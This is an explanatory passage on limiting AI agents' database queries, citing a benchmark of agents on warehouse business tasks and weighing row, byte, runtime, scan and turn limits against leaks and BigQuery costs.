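An agent can do harm without an attacker or excess permissions. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) simulated a food delivery company with a 235-table warehouse and gave 14 models 210 business tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of them. Models often analysed the wrong quantity. In one forecasting task, using April's $1.44 million as the forecast for May would have been wrong by $1.41 million.

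Many of these tasks are harder than Ana's question, but the simulated warehouse has none of the outdated and contradictory tables that build up in real ones. A role with access to four tables gives the agent less to search through, which might help, but it doesn't correct a wrong calculation. Ana should be able to see the query and the tables behind each answer.

Permitted queries can also run up a bill. Tomitsuka and colleagues ran the agents on BigQuery. At $6.25 per tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes) scanned, reading their whole 941 GB warehouse once would cost about $5.35. A runaway task could cost far more. The benchmark stopped each run after 500 model turns, and an agent that scanned the whole warehouse on every turn would have spent about $2,700 by then.

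The retailer can set several limits to contain both leaks and bills:

| Limit | What it contains | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rows per result | Bulk copying | Many small queries; long lists that Ana needs |
| Total bytes returned per task | Copying spread over many queries | A short but very sensitive result |
| Running time per query | Enormous joins | Slow queries that are legitimate |
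| Data scanned per task | The bill on BigQuery | Large analyses stop partway |
| Model turns per task | Agents stuck in a loop | Long exploratory work |

BigQuery can reject a query that would scan more than a set amount of data, and Snowflake can end one that runs longer than a set time. The broker can count rows, bytes and turns over a whole task.

A row limit needs a size limit too, because SQL can pack thousands of values into a single row. The size limit also has to be fairly tight. Snowflake's MCP server cuts off a response at 250 KB, which still leaves room for the email addresses of 10,000 customers at 25 bytes each. The answer to Ana's returns question is far smaller, at 80 rows for 40 product categories over two months.

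Limits on the result also don't save computing power, because the warehouse has already run the query. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes capping the intermediate results inside a query, which would stop a runaway join before it finished. Whichever limit applies, the tool should flag any shortened result to the agent. Otherwise the agent may add up the first 500 rows and give Ana the sum as the total.
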